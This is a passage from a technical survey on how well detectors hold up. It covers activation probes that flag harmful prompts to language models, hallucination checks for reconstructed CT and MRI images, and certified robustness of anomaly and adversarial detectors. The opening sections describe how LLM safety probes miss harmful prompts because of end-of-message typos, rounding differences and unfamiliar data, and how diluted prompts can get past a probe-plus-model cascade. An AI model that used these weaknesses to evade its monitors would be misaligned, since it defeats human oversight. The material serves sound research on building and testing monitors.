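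A small amount of data in the target language may fix much of this. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) describes a classifier that takes its harmfulness directions from high-resource languages and then calibrates on examples in the target language. Its best version reached balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracies on harmful and harmless prompts) of 0.933 and 0.902 on two other multilingual benchmarks. Because the two papers used different benchmarks, these figures do not show how much accuracy calibration would recover on harmless prompts that look harmful.

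Text classifiers have similar problems. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), one moderation classifier caught implicit hate largely through words such as "gay" and "black", which also caused its false alarms. Its misses and false alarms had a rank correlation of −0.91 across eleven languages, meaning that it tended to flag more harmless speech in the languages where it missed less harmful speech.

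### Typing errors and rounding errors

Some changes to a message preserve its meaning but move the language model's hidden vectors. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) found that a typo rotates the hidden vector at that token by 43 to 56 degrees on average. The effect falls below 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens, so a probe that reads only the last token is most vulnerable to typos near the end of a message.

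One experiment tested probes for malicious prompts on Llama-3.1-8B. An average of 3.3 character edits, such as a typo in the last word and a missing full stop, reduced a last-token probe's detection rate from 97.4% to 85.4% at a false-positive rate of 1%. Its AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. Probes that used attention or maximum pooling over the whole message lost no more than half a percentage point.

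When every second word contained a typo, the last-token probe lost 6.9 points and attention pooling lost 3.8. A probe that averaged over the message lost 16.8 because few undamaged tokens were left to average.

David and colleagues reduced the last-token probe's loss in detection rate by adding about 30 fixed tokens after each message and reading the vector at the end of those tokens, where the effect of the typos has faded. The probe then detected 99.3% on clean messages and 98.7% on those with a few edits. Training on messages with typos helped less, giving a detection rate of 93.8% on the edited messages.

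A monitor can give different verdicts even on identical text. Servers process prompts in batches, and the batch size affects how the hardware rounds numbers. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes on film-review sentiment and spam, then varied the batch size and numerical precision. Only 0.076% of verdicts on prompts changed. The changes went in both directions and partly cancelled out, so many of them did not show up in overall accuracy.

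Rounding matters more once the model starts generating text, because a tiny difference can change which word comes next, and the texts then diverge. With the common 16-bit format bfloat16, changing the batch size led to a different token in 25% of cases by the twentieth token. The probes' verdicts changed mainly because the text did. Where the tokens differed, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with at most 0.15% where they matched.

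### When false alarms must be rare

McKenzie and colleagues tested their high-stakes probes on six datasets that differed from the synthetic training data, including medical notes and conversations with chatbots. The average AUROC was above 0.91, but at a false-positive rate of 1% the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best text-reading model caught 55%. Ordinary traffic may be even harder to classify, because the researchers had removed ambiguous conversations. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the new setting to the probe's training data improved its performance considerably.

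Prompts from a new source can weaken a monitor more than typos do. David and colleagues trained probes on 29 datasets, then repeated the training with whole datasets held out for testing. AUROC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the probe design. On held-out datasets with both harmful and harmless prompts, the last-token probe caught only 38.9% of malicious prompts at a 1% false-positive rate, even though the prompts had no typos and a new threshold was set for each test.

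A probe can instead serve as a first filter. Kramár and colleagues sent Gemini 2.5 Flash the 8% of prompts on which their probe was least certain, and used the probe's decision for the rest. The combination had a lower weighted error than either monitor alone, though the uncertainty in these estimates was large. The second model can correct the probe's errors only on the prompts it receives. If averaging dilutes a harmful request until the prompt scores like any harmless one, the probe confidently classifies the prompt as harmless and doesn't pass it on.

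## Detecting hallucinated structures in reconstructed images

The obvious way to check a reconstructed image x̂ is to test its data consistency. This test computes the residual ‖Ax̂ − y‖, the size of the difference between a simulated scan of x̂ and the recorded measurements y, and rejects x̂ if the residual is larger than noise can explain. It needs no reference image, so a hospital can run it on every scan.

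### Where agreement with the measurements stops helping

Suppose an object has two values, (x₁, x₂), and the scanner records only x₁. The true object is (1, 0), but the network returns (1, 0.8). A simulated scan of this output gives 1, which matches the recorded value, so the output passes a consistency check. The false feature, (0, 0.8), lies in the scanner's null space.

In *HalluGen*, Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) call a hallucination "intrinsic" if it contradicts the measurements and "extrinsic" if it agrees with them. The consistency check can find only intrinsic ones, and noise hides some of those. Suppose a scan has 10,000 measurements, each with noise of standard deviation 0.01. Even a perfect image then leaves a residual of about 1. A false feature that changes the measurements by 0.1 (in the ℓ2 norm), ten times the noise in a single measurement, raises the residual to only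 about 1.005. Noise alone makes the residual vary by about 0.007 from scan to scan, so the check misses the feature.

### Measured and unmeasured parts of an image

Bhadra and colleagues locate the errors that the check misses by splitting an image into two parts. They use the singular value decomposition of A, which expresses any image as a weighted sum of perpendicular patterns and shows how strongly the scanner records each one. Patterns that the scanner doesn't record at all make up the null space. Patterns that it records very weakly are almost as hard to recover, because recovering them magnifies the noise.

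Bhadra and colleagues therefore choose a cut-off and assign every weaker pattern to a "generalized null space". Let A⁺ be the matrix that inverts the scanner for the remaining patterns only. An image x then splits into

x_meas = A⁺Ax

x_null = x − A⁺Ax

For example, a scanner that records x₁ and 0.01·x₂ has no true null space. But noise of 0.01 in the second reading becomes an error of 1 in the recovered x₂. A cut-off of 0.1 on the singular values puts x₂ in the generalized null space, because its singular value is only 0.01.

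The split leads to two hallucination maps. The measurement map compares the measured part of the reconstruction with A⁺y, the stable estimate from the data. The null-space map subtracts the unmeasured part of the true object from that of the reconstruction. Suppose the scanner records only x₁, without noise, and the network reconstructs (1, 0) as (1.1, 0.8). An ordinary error map gives (0.1, 0.8). The measurement map gives (0.1, 0), an error the network could have avoided by using the data, and the null-space map gives (0, 0.8), which came from the network's prior knowledge.

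The null-space map requires the true object, so it is usable in developers' tests but not on hospital patients. Its values also differ from zero almost everywhere, since no method fills in the unmeasured part perfectly, so someone has to choose a threshold that separates false structures from harmless deviations. According to *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, no universal rule exists for choosing this threshold, and one that suits one task may work badly on another.

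The decomposition can also be too large to compute. For a 256 × 256 pixel image and a third as many measurements, A has about 1.4 billion entries, or more than 11 gigabytes at eight bytes each. Some scanners have a simpler structure that gives A⁺ directly, but developers outside the manufacturer may not know A.

### Comparing small patches with a full scan

Scanning Fourier ring correlation (sFRC), developed at the US Food and Drug Administration, does not need the scanner's matrix. It compares small patches of the reconstruction with a reference image made from a full scan of the same object. The patches are small because the hallucinations that people overlook are usually small, and the correct parts of an image would dominate a comparison of the whole.

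The method has five steps:

1. Cut both images into patches at the same positions.
2. Apply a Fourier transform to each patch, which expresses it as a sum of waves, from coarse (low frequency) to fine (high frequency).
3. Group the waves into rings of similar frequency, and compute the correlation between the two patches for each ring.
4. Find the frequency at which the correlation falls below a fixed level, such as 0.5.
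5. Flag the patch if this frequency is at or below the hallucination threshold.

If F₁ and F₂ are the Fourier transforms of the two patches, the correlation for a ring is

FRC = Σ F₁F₂* / √(Σ|F₁|² · Σ|F₂|²)

where the sums run over the ring and the asterisk marks the complex conjugate. The developers set the hallucination threshold with patches that are known to contain hallucinations. If three such patches lose their correlation at frequencies of 0.20, 0.28 and 0.31, the threshold goes just above 0.31. A new patch that stays correlated up to 0.40 then passes.

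In one experiment, networks restored CT images that the developers had shrunk by a factor of four. The developers marked three kinds of hallucination (false plaques, indentations and distortions) on five slices and derived a threshold of 0.35 cycles per millimetre from them. They then relaxed it to 0.33, about 32% of the highest frequency the pixels can represent. Patches of 64 × 64 pixels worked best. Patches of 96 × 96 or more tended to hide hallucinations, and those of 32 × 32 or less caused more false alarms.

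One network, SRGAN, was trained on smoothly processed images of six patients. On 188 slices from another patient, sFRC flagged 3.7% of patches when the images were smoothly processed and 6.5% when they were sharply processed. It also flagged kinds of error that nobody had marked. In one place, the network had made fat look like air, which could mislead a radiologist because even a little air in an unexpected place can be a sign of disease. However, the five marked slices came from the same patient as the test slices, so the experiment does not show that the threshold suits other patients.

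The other main experiment used MRI scans of children's brains. The developers tuned sFRC on one scan, using the map by Bhadra and colleagues, and tested it on four others. The table gives results for the sharp CT images and the MRI scans. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) rises as the squared error falls. The Hellinger distance, explained below, is lower for more similar images.

| Data | Reconstruction method | PSNR (decibels) | Hellinger distance | Patches flagged by sFRC |
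|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | Bicubic interpolation | 32.86 | 0.277 | 39.0% |
| CT | SRGAN | 33.72 | 0.302 | 6.5% |
| CT | SR-WGAN, a newer network | 36.05 | 0.242 | 7.5% |
| MRI, full scan | Direct inversion | 30.54 | 0.264 | 1.0% |
| MRI, half the data | Direct inversion | 29.23 | 0.240 | 11.2% |
| MRI, a third of the data | Direct inversion | 27.67 | 0.233 | 30.6% |
| MRI, a third of the data | U-Net, a neural network | 28.18 | 0.230 | 21.9% |
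| MRI, a third of the data | Total variation | 28.13 | 0.223 | 21.4% |

The last column, which the developers call a hallucination rate, also counts other errors. Bicubic interpolation has by far the most flagged CT patches, even though it computes each new pixel from its neighbours, which blurs an image but is unlikely to create a false blood vessel. Any loss of agreement at middle frequencies can trigger a flag, whether the cause is false structure, missing structure or blur. The developers also found that ordinary artefacts cause sFRC to flag most patches, and they recommend simpler measures for the visible errors of linear methods.

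The rate of flagged patches can still show differences between learned methods that PSNR does not. SR-WGAN had a smaller squared error than SRGAN but more flagged patches, though the developers acknowledge that the extra flags could be false positives. On the MRI scans, the neural network had about as many flagged patches as total variation, even though it was trained on adult brains.

A medical officer and the developers reviewed the flagged patches in the MRI images and found anomalies in most of them. Nobody labelled every patch, so the method's detection rate and false-positive rate are unknown. The developers report that sFRC missed several hallucinated regions on one CT slice but flagged the corresponding regions in neighbouring slices. They also report that, on the MRI scans, both sFRC and the map by Bhadra and colleagues missed a region with thickened grey matter and abnormal folds,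 and that each missed errors the other found.

The choice of settings can also determine whether sFRC flags anything. In a CT image reconstructed from 36 views, it flagged nothing at a threshold of 0.33. With a threshold of 0.50 and smaller patches, it flagged several regions, including abnormal bowel structure and false dark bands, which a medical officer confirmed against the full scan.

### One number for two distributions

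The Hallucination Index, which Tivnan and colleagues proposed in 2024, compares distributions of images instead of pairs of patches. As Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues (2025) explain in *CHEM*, it measures the Hellinger distance between the distribution of a method's reconstructions and a reference distribution representing zero hallucination. The reference comes from the forward diffusion process, which gradually adds noise to an image. The Index approximates both distributions as multivariate normal.

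For two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ and means μ₁ and μ₂, the Hellinger distance d is given by

d² = 1 − exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / 8σ²)

The distance is 0 for identical curves and approaches 1 as they move apart. For curves with σ = 1 and means that differ by 2, it is about 0.63. A single distance cannot show where a false structure lies, and a small false structure may hardly change the distance.

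The table above shows a possible example. sFRC flagged far fewer patches in the fully sampled MRI scans than in the neural network's images, yet the fully sampled scans have a greater Hellinger distance. The developers of sFRC conclude that the distance is inconsistent with the hallucinations they found. This is weak evidence against the Index because it comes from a competing method and covers only four scans, and the differences are not much larger than the variation between scans. Also, Tivnan and colleagues designed the Index for generative methods, which can produce a distribution of images from one scan, whereas the neural network and total variation each produce only one image.

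On smooth CT images, the Hellinger distance was lower for bicubic interpolation (0.216) than for SR-WGAN (0.259) or SRGAN (0.328). That order makes sense if the aim is to penalise invented structures and ignore blur. But on the sharp images, SR-WGAN had the lowest distance of the three.

### Errors larger than a network usually makes

The conformal hallucination estimation metric (CHEM), by Li and colleagues, is designed to detect errors that are unusually large for the network being tested. It uses either wavelet coefficients, which express an image as a sum of local patterns at several scales, or shearlet coefficients, which also capture direction.

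A developer runs the network on a calibration set of images whose true versions are known and records the error in each coefficient. CHEM then sets a margin R for each coefficient that should contain the error in all but a fraction α of new images. With 999 calibration images and α = 1%, the simplest version uses the 990th-smallest error as the margin. A new error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it exceeds the margin at most 1% of the time. This guarantee holds for any error distribution if new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images, so a new scanner can invalidate it.

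If the network gives a coefficient the value p and its true value is t, the score is

max(0, |p − t| − R)

With p = 0.9, t = 0.1 and R = 0.3, the score is 0.5. CHEM rates a network by capping each score and averaging the scores over test images. It can also convert high-scoring coefficients back into an image to show where false structures are likely. Scoring and calibration both require the true image, so CHEM is another laboratory test.

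Wavelets help because they concentrate a structured error in a few coefficients. If a false structure has an ℓ2 norm of 1 and occupies four coefficients, at least one has a magnitude of 0.5 or more. If the same norm is spread evenly over 10,000 coefficients, each has a magnitude of 0.01. With a margin of 0.1, CHEM would detect the concentrated error but not the diffuse one. Li and colleagues prove that the probability of missing a concentrated error falls exponentially as the error grows beyond the margin.

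The margin can also hide hallucinations that a network produces regularly. Suppose a network adds a false feature of size 0.8 to one coefficient in 5% of calibration images. A fixed margin that contains 99% of the errors must then be at least 0.8, so the same false feature scores zero in the test. CHEM can adapt the margin to each image, but this helps only if the initial estimate of the margin separates the affected images from the others. A low score therefore means that the network's errors are rarely larger than usual, but its usual errors may be serious.

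Li and colleagues tested CHEM on blurred images of galaxies and on photographs shrunk by a factor of four, but not on medical images. In the galaxy images, a U-Net trained to minimise squared error produced visible false textures, and CHEM located them. Learnlets, a much smaller network built from learned wavelet-like filters, had a similar squared error but much lower CHEM scores. As the U-Net trained, its training loss kept falling but its CHEM score eventually rose, so a developer who watched only the loss would have trained it for too long.

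The methods for reconstructing photographs also ranked differently on accuracy and CHEM. Diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), which uses a diffusion model to generate images that fit the measurements, did well on average squared error but had some very high CHEM scores. RAM, a general-purpose reconstruction network, had a worse squared error but some of the lowest CHEM scores.

CHEM's maps are much more concentrated than null-space maps. On one galaxy image, the effective area was about 2% of the image for CHEM and 47% for the null-space map. But a concentrated map may still be wrong, and someone still has to choose a threshold. For galaxies, Li and colleagues display only fine-scale coefficients at least 0.5 standard deviations above the average. For photographs, they use 1.5.

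Li and colleagues compared the strongest 1% of pixels in the two maps. Pixels marked in both maps made up 3% to 5% of those marked in either, compared with 0.5% expected by chance. They emphasise that this is well above chance, but the maps shared only about 6% to 10% of each map's strongest pixels. Without labelled hallucinations, nobody can tell which map was right where they differed.

### Making labelled hallucinations

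To measure how well a detector finds hallucinations, researchers need images where they already know the hallucinations' locations. Labelling real hallucinations requires someone to detect them first. Kim and colleagues asked two experts to mark hallucinated patches in 50 images, and the experts' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.30. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and Kim and colleagues give 0.60 as the accepted minimum. If each expert marked 20% of the patches, a kappa of 0.30 would mean that the second expert marked only 44% of the patches marked by the first.

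Li and colleagues describe a method that uses a language model to grade images for hallucination from 1 to 5, then trains smaller networks on the grades. The language model's grades correlated well with those of 11 people, but the model may introduce hallucinations of its own.

HalluGen avoids labelling by creating false structures at known positions. It starts from DPS, which repeatedly removes noise from an image and adjusts it to fit the measurements. HalluGen selects between one and three patches, each 16 to 24 pixels wide, in richly textured parts of the image. To create an intrinsic hallucination, it reverses the adjustment inside those patches:

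new image = denoised image − λ∇(mismatch outside the patches) + γ∇(mismatch inside the patches)

Here ∇ is the gradient, the mismatch is the squared difference from the measurements, and λ and γ set the strength of each adjustment. For an extrinsic hallucination, HalluGen keeps the whole image consistent with the measurements but pushes the patches away from the true image, both in their pixels and in the features that a pretrained network computes from them. It stops pushing during the last steps so the diffusion model can blend the false structure into its surroundings. Finally, it rejects images in which the change is too small or of the wrong kind.

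Kim and colleagues applied HalluGen to 1,450 brain images, which they had degraded to imitate scans from a weak MRI scanner. They produced three versions of each image, one with an intrinsic hallucination, one with an extrinsic hallucination and one meant to have none, for a total of 4,350. Inside the altered patches, the overlap between tissue types in the generated and true images fell from 0.86 to 0.36. When two experts tried to tell HalluGen's images from ordinary DPS reconstructions, they were right 50.5% of the time.

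### SHAFE and the older image metrics

Kim and colleagues used the new dataset to test existing image metrics and one of their own, SHAFE (semantic hallucination assessment via feature evaluation). SHAFE takes a reconstruction and the true image, removes the finest detail from both, and passes them through a pretrained network. It then computes the difference δᵢ between the features of the two images at each patch i. The score is a weighted average,

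SHAFE = Σ wᵢδᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(δᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(δⱼ/τ)

where a small τ gives almost all the weight to the worst patches. Suppose an image has 256 patches, of which 255 differ from the true image by 0.02 and one by 0.20. The plain average is 0.0207, hardly more than for an image without the bad patch. With τ = 0.01, the SHAFE score is almost exactly 0.20.

The table compares three older metrics with three versions of SHAFE, each of which uses a different pretrained network. MS-SSIM computes structural similarity at several scales, and LPIPS averages the differences between network features. Misses and false alarms are for the synthetic images, at the threshold Kim and colleagues considered optimal. For the last column, Kim and colleagues labelled 300 outputs of three real restoration networks by hand.

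| Metric | AUROC, intrinsic | AUROC, extrinsic | Misses | False alarms | AUROC, real outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.59 | 0.51 | 62% | 28% | 0.58 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.79 | 0.21 | 36% | 57% | 0.57 |
| LPIPS | 0.51 | 0.50 | 26% | 70% | 0.42 |
| SHAFE, ResNet50 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 27% | 25% | 0.58 |
| SHAFE, MedSAM | 0.81 | 0.75 | 32% | 14% | 0.70 |
| SHAFE, DINOv3 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 30% | 26% | 0.79 |

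Kim and colleagues report that SHAFE raises the AUROC by 0.25 and lowers the share of missed hallucinations by 24 percentage points, but they don't name the metric they compare it with. Both figures roughly match the difference between the average of the three SHAFE versions and the average of the seven older metrics in the full comparison. The best older metrics perform much closer to SHAFE. MS-SSIM has a higher AUROC than one version of SHAFE on intrinsic hallucinations, and LPIPS misses fewer hallucinations than any version, though it raises false alarms on 70% of clean images.

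SHAFE most clearly outperforms older metrics on extrinsic hallucinations, where none of them exceeds 0.54. It tends to miss fine periodic artefacts, such as grid patterns, because it removes fine detail first. It can also give high scores to harmless brightness differences at the edge of the brain.

### Whether synthetic hallucinations stand in for real ones

The experts' result of 50.5% shows that the synthetic images look realistic, but not that they contain the errors that real restoration networks make. A better test is whether a metric that does well on synthetic hallucinations also does well on real ones.

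The SHAFE results are mixed on this point. Two of the three versions beat every older metric on real outputs, so the synthetic images evidently capture something useful. But the DINOv3 version, which was the best on real outputs, had the lowest average AUROC of the three on synthetic images. The ResNet50 version was the best on intrinsic hallucinations but did no better than PSNR on real outputs. A developer choosing among the three from synthetic results alone would have rejected the version that performed best on real outputs. Differences between human labels may explain part of this mismatch, since the labels for real outputs depend on the kind of judgement that HalluGen was meant to avoid.

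The "clean" images may contain false structures too, because they are DPS reconstructions. Li and colleagues found more high-risk regions in a DPS reconstruction of a photograph than in plain interpolation. If some of the clean brain images do contain false structures, a metric's correct high scores for those images would be counted as false alarms.

The dataset also covers only healthy adult brains, so it contains no tumours for a network to erase and no disease that could resemble a false structure. HalluGen has difficulty creating hallucinations in smooth tissue, where the diffusion model tends to restore the normal appearance, so the dataset may under-represent false lesions there.

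### Checks without a reference image

A hospital that shortens its scans has no full scan to compare the reconstruction with. Besides the consistency check, it can look for hallucinated structures by repeating the measurement, comparing reconstructions from several models, or using a model trained to predict errors.

Repeating a scan with the same settings reveals hallucinations that depend on noise. The unstable network described earlier, which returns (0, 100·y), shows a false feature in about 31% of scans of the blank object. Two independent scans would disagree about 43% of the time and both show it about 10% of the time. Repetition does not help with a network that returns (1, 0.8) whenever x₁ is 1, because the false feature appears in every scan. Fourier ring correlation, which normally compares repeated scans to estimate, for instance, a microscope's resolution, would give a perfect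 correlation between two outputs of such a network.

Repeating the scan with different settings is more informative because it can change the null space. If a second scan records x₁ + x₂, the true object gives 1, while the network's output would give 1.8. The mismatch exposes the false feature, but the second scan takes some of the time that the shorter scan was meant to save.

If two models disagree, at least one is wrong. For example, if one returns (1, 0.8) and the other returns (1, 0.1), their outputs are 0.7 apart, so at least one has an error of 0.35 or more. Agreement doesn't prove that the models are right, because models trained on the same images may fill the null space with the same false feature. Samples from a single diffusion model can also agree on a false feature.

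A model can also predict the size of its errors. Li and colleagues tested a method called risk-controlling prediction sets. A trained network predicts an interval around each pixel, and the intervals are widened until they contain a chosen share of true values. If that share is 99%, about 655 of the 65,536 pixels in a 256 × 256 image may lie outside their intervals. A false lesion of 100 pixels could fit within this allowance. The uncertainty was also spread over 98% of one galaxy image and 85% of one photograph, so it gave little indication of where to look.

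Finally, a detector can be trained to take both the reconstruction and the measurements as input. Kim and colleagues trained one on images generated by HalluGen. Its AUROC was 0.91 for intrinsic hallucinations, 0.77 for extrinsic ones and 0.73 for real outputs. It did better on intrinsic hallucinations because they contradict the measurements. For extrinsic ones, it has to rely on how plausible the image looks or on traces left by HalluGen.

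Training cannot remove this limit. In the two-value example, the detector receives the measurement 1 and the image (1, 0.8) both when the second value is real and when the network hallucinated it. It has to give the same score in both cases, so it can only learn which is more common in its training data. A detector trained only on healthy brains could confidently classify a real tumour as a hallucination.

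## Checking whether a verdict is stable, and what can be proved

An operator who cannot tell whether a verdict is correct can still check how easily it changes. Repeating the scoring, searching for inputs that the detector wrongly accepts and comparing a network's layers can expose a weak detector. Even if these checks find nothing, a harmful change may still exist, and only a certificate can rule it out.

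### Noisy copies and distant inputs

Suppose a monitor scores 300 copies of an input, each with a little random noise, and the verdict never changes. If noise flipped the verdict 1% of the time, all 300 copies would get the same verdict in only about 5% of tests, so the true rate is probably below 1%. A verdict that flips on 60 of the 300 copies is fragile, and the monitor could refer that input to a person.

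This check tests stability only against the kind of noise it uses. The earlier linear score with 10,000 pixels would pass the check with noise of 0.01 per pixel, although a worst-case change of that size causes a false alarm.

A detector can also be stable where its verdict ought to change. Bouman and Heskes recommended searching autoencoders for abnormal inputs that they reconstruct well, and the same search works for any score with a usable gradient. The search starts from an input that no normal process would produce and uses the gradient to lower its score. For the two sensors that normally agree on a reading between 0 and 1, the score is (x₁ − x₂)²/4. A search that starts at (100, 60), where the score is 400, ends at (80, 80), where the score is 0. The search must stay away from normal data, or it may find a normal input. It can also get stuck in a local minimum, so a failed search is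 weak evidence that the detector gives no abnormal input a low score.

### How a disturbance grows from layer to layer

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, describe a detector that protects an image classifier from adversarial inputs. It relies on a difference in how disturbances pass through the classifier. For an image and an altered copy, let dₖ be the average squared difference between their representations at layer k. The amplification from one layer to the next is roughly

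Aₖ = dₖ₊₁ / dₖ

Each amplification is the difference at one layer divided by the difference at the layer before, so differences of 0.01, 0.012 and 0.24 at three successive layers give amplifications of 1.2 and 20. Yun and colleagues set a limit for each layer using crops, flips and random noise, then tested 12 combinations of dataset and classifier. At least one amplification exceeded its limit for 3.6% of these harmless changes and for 87.5% of attacks. On average, a single layer accounted for 70% of an attack's total amplification.

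A running monitor has no clean copy of the image for comparison, so the detector uses two indirect scores. For the first, small networks trained on unaltered images try to recover the outputs of earlier layers from the output of a late layer. The score depends on how large their errors are and how concentrated they are in a few layers. For the second, the detector slightly transforms the image and measures how much the classifier's answer changes relative to the change inside the network. It then converts both scores to a standard normal scale and adds their squares. If the scores were independent, the sum would exceed 5.99 for 5% of unaltered images. With 5.99 as the threshold, scores of 2.0 and 1.5 would raise an alarm because their squares add up to 6.25.

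The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with an attack budget of 8/255. System robust accuracy is the share of attacked images that the classifier still gets right or the detector flags. Except in the first row, it counts only images that the classifier got right before the attack. The end-to-end attack uses PGD to fool the classifier and lower the detector's score at the same time, and the ranges cover three ways of weighting these two aims.

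| Classifier | Attack | False-positive rate | System robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | PGD on the classifier only | 5% | 99.3% |
| Standard | Orthogonal-PGD on both | 5% | 33.7% |
| Standard | End-to-end PGD on both | 5% | 20.7–23.4% |
| Standard | End-to-end PGD on both | 50% | 68.5–74.8% |
| Adversarially trained | End-to-end PGD on both | 5% | 93.3–93.6% |

The detector adds little protection to a standard classifier once the attacker knows about it. The system does far better with an adversarially trained classifier, but the detector may not be the main reason. BEYOND, an older detector of a different design, reached 93.2% with such a classifier at a false-positive rate of 25%, but only 19.5% with a standard one.

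Another comparison isolates the detector's contribution. Under an adaptive attack, an adversarially trained classifier got 55.88% of images right by itself, and adding the detector raised system robust accuracy to 83.08%. The detector flagged 73.03% of the attacked images. These figures imply that it flagged about 82% of the images the classifier still got right, but only 62% of those it got wrong. Yun and colleagues do not state the false-positive rate for this comparison, so it is unknown how many false alarms accompanied the gain.

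Random noise did not reveal the weakness. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, noise of up to 8/255 that left the classifier's answer unchanged produced a false-alarm rate of 4.5%. Among stronger ordinary changes, severe pixelation raised the rate to 79% and strong Gaussian noise raised it to 35%. Resetting the thresholds on images with the same changes brought both rates back to about 5%.

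Yun and colleagues can prove an upper bound on the false-positive rate, but they can't prove that a verdict is stable. They set the threshold by ranking calibration scores, much as CHEM sets its margin, so a new normal image raises an alarm with at most the chosen probability. The guarantee has the same condition as CHEM's, which pixelation violates by changing the distribution of the images.

### The Lipschitz margin

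Suppose a detector's score S has a Lipschitz constant L, so that a change of size r in the input moves the score by at most L·r. The verdict cannot change until the score reaches the threshold τ, so it is certain to hold for every change smaller than

r = |S(x) − τ| / L

A score of 0.9, a threshold of 0.5 and L = 10 give a radius of 0.4/10 = 0.04. If this is an ℓ2 radius and brightness runs from 0 to 1, it allows a single pixel to change by about ten levels on the usual 0–255 scale. A change spread evenly over a 256 × 256 greyscale image can be only about 0.04 of a level per pixel.

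The certificate requires an upper bound on L. Measuring the steepest slope among many pairs of inputs gives only a lower bound, because a steeper pair may exist elsewhere. Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives a valid upper bound, but often a very loose one. For example, one layer might turn (x₁, x₂) into (10x₁, 0.1x₂), and the next might undo this. The network then returns its input unchanged, so its true constant is 1, but the product of the layers' constants is 100. Using the product would make every certified radius a hundredth of what the true constant would give.

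A certificate covers wrong verdicts as well as right ones. If an anomaly scores 0.1 with the same threshold and L, the detector is certain to miss every input within 0.04 of it. Finding one false normal therefore proves that there is a ball of them around it.

The radius also applies only to the detector's input. If that input comes from a reconstruction with a Lipschitz constant of 100, the radius shrinks to 0.0004 in the raw measurements.

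### A detector with a proven bound

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching*, apply this idea to tables of numerical data. Flow matching trains a network to predict the velocities that carry samples from one distribution to another. Their method, TCCM, simplifies this by training a network f to return −x for every normal input x, an arrow from x to the origin. The network also receives a time between 0 and 1, which is fixed at 1 during detection. The anomaly score is

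S(x) = ‖f(x) + x‖₂

If x = (3, 4) and the network returns (−2.9, −4.1), the score is about 0.14. If it returns (−1, −2), the score is about 2.8.

The paper proves that if f has Lipschitz constant L, the score's Lipschitz constant is at most L + 1. When x moves by r, f(x) moves by at most L·r, so the score changes by at most (L + 1)·r. The certified radius is therefore |S(x) − τ| / (L + 1).

Every ReLU network has some finite L, but the theorem guarantees little until someone computes L. If each of a network's three layers could magnify a difference fivefold, the bound would be L ≤ 125, and a margin of 0.4 would give a radius of about 0.003. Li and colleagues note that training can limit L. But f has to follow −x wherever normal data vary, so L cannot fall far below 1 without creating errors on normal inputs. The formula therefore gives a radius of at most little more than half the margin.

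A small L does not ensure detection either. A network that returned −x everywhere would have L = 1 and a stable score of 0 for every anomaly, much like an autoencoder that copies its input. Another theorem in the paper shows that anomalies score higher on average than normal data, but it assumes that the two come from separate mixtures of bell curves and that the learned arrows do not fit the anomalies, which is close to assuming that the detector works.

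The main experiments measure accuracy and speed on unaltered data. TCCM had the best average AUROC rank, 5.7, among 45 methods across 47 datasets. It scored new data about 1,570 times faster on average than the runner-up. These experiments include no attacks and report no certified radii, so "provably robust" in the title refers to the inequality.

### A vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing gives a certificate without a Lipschitz constant for the network. It replaces the detector with a vote: add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, record the verdict, repeat many times and return the majority verdict. If that verdict has a probability of at least p under the noise, with p above one half, no change with an ℓ2 norm below

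r = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.58.

The linear score shows why we can learn about worst-case changes from large random noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 per pixel gives the score a standard deviation of 0.25 too, because the squared weights add up to 1. A normal image lies 0.5 below the threshold, or two standard deviations, so the detector calls 97.7% of its noisy copies normal. The formula gives a radius of 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, which is exactly the ℓ2 distance to the threshold. The attack that changed every pixel by 0.01 has an ℓ2 norm of 1, so it is outside the certified region. For a non-linear detector the formula gives a lower bound, because no detector with the same vote share can lose its majority after a smaller change.

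The noise has to be much larger than the per-pixel changes the certificate covers. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74, three times the certified radius of 0.58. If every value changes equally, that radius guarantees the verdict only for changes of up to about 2.7 brightness levels per value. For a 448 × 448 colour image, the same radius covers changes of less than a fifth of a level per value.

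Raising σ to 0.75 would give a radius of 1.74 at the same vote share, but the detector would then have to recognise defects under noise with a standard deviation of three-quarters of the brightness range, which would probably hide faint scratches. Taking more votes instead of raising σ is impractical. The share p must be a statistical lower bound, and establishing a bound of 99% with 99.9% confidence takes 688 unanimous votes. Reaching a radius of 1.74 with σ = 0.25 would take about four trillion.

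The certificate also applies only to the vote, whose false-positive and detection rates may differ from the original detector's. It has a small chance of being wrong because it is based on a finite number of votes.

Interval bounds work better when the limit is on how much each pixel can change. They give every pixel a range, such as 0.4 to 0.6, and calculate the range that each layer's outputs could take. If the final score's whole range is on one side of the threshold, no change within the limit can alter the verdict. But the calculation ignores links between values, so its ranges can be too wide. If a score subtracts one copy of that pixel from another, it is always 0, but the calculated range is −0.2 to 0.2.

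### Why detecting an attack is nearly as hard as resisting it

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proves that, if computing time doesn't matter, the best detector of altered images can handle perturbations at most twice as large as the best classifier can.

In his theorem, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust on an image at distance ε if it classifies the unaltered image correctly, and either rejects or correctly classifies every version within ε. From such a detector, Tramèr builds an ordinary classifier that is robust at ε/2:

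1. If the detector accepts the input, return its answer.
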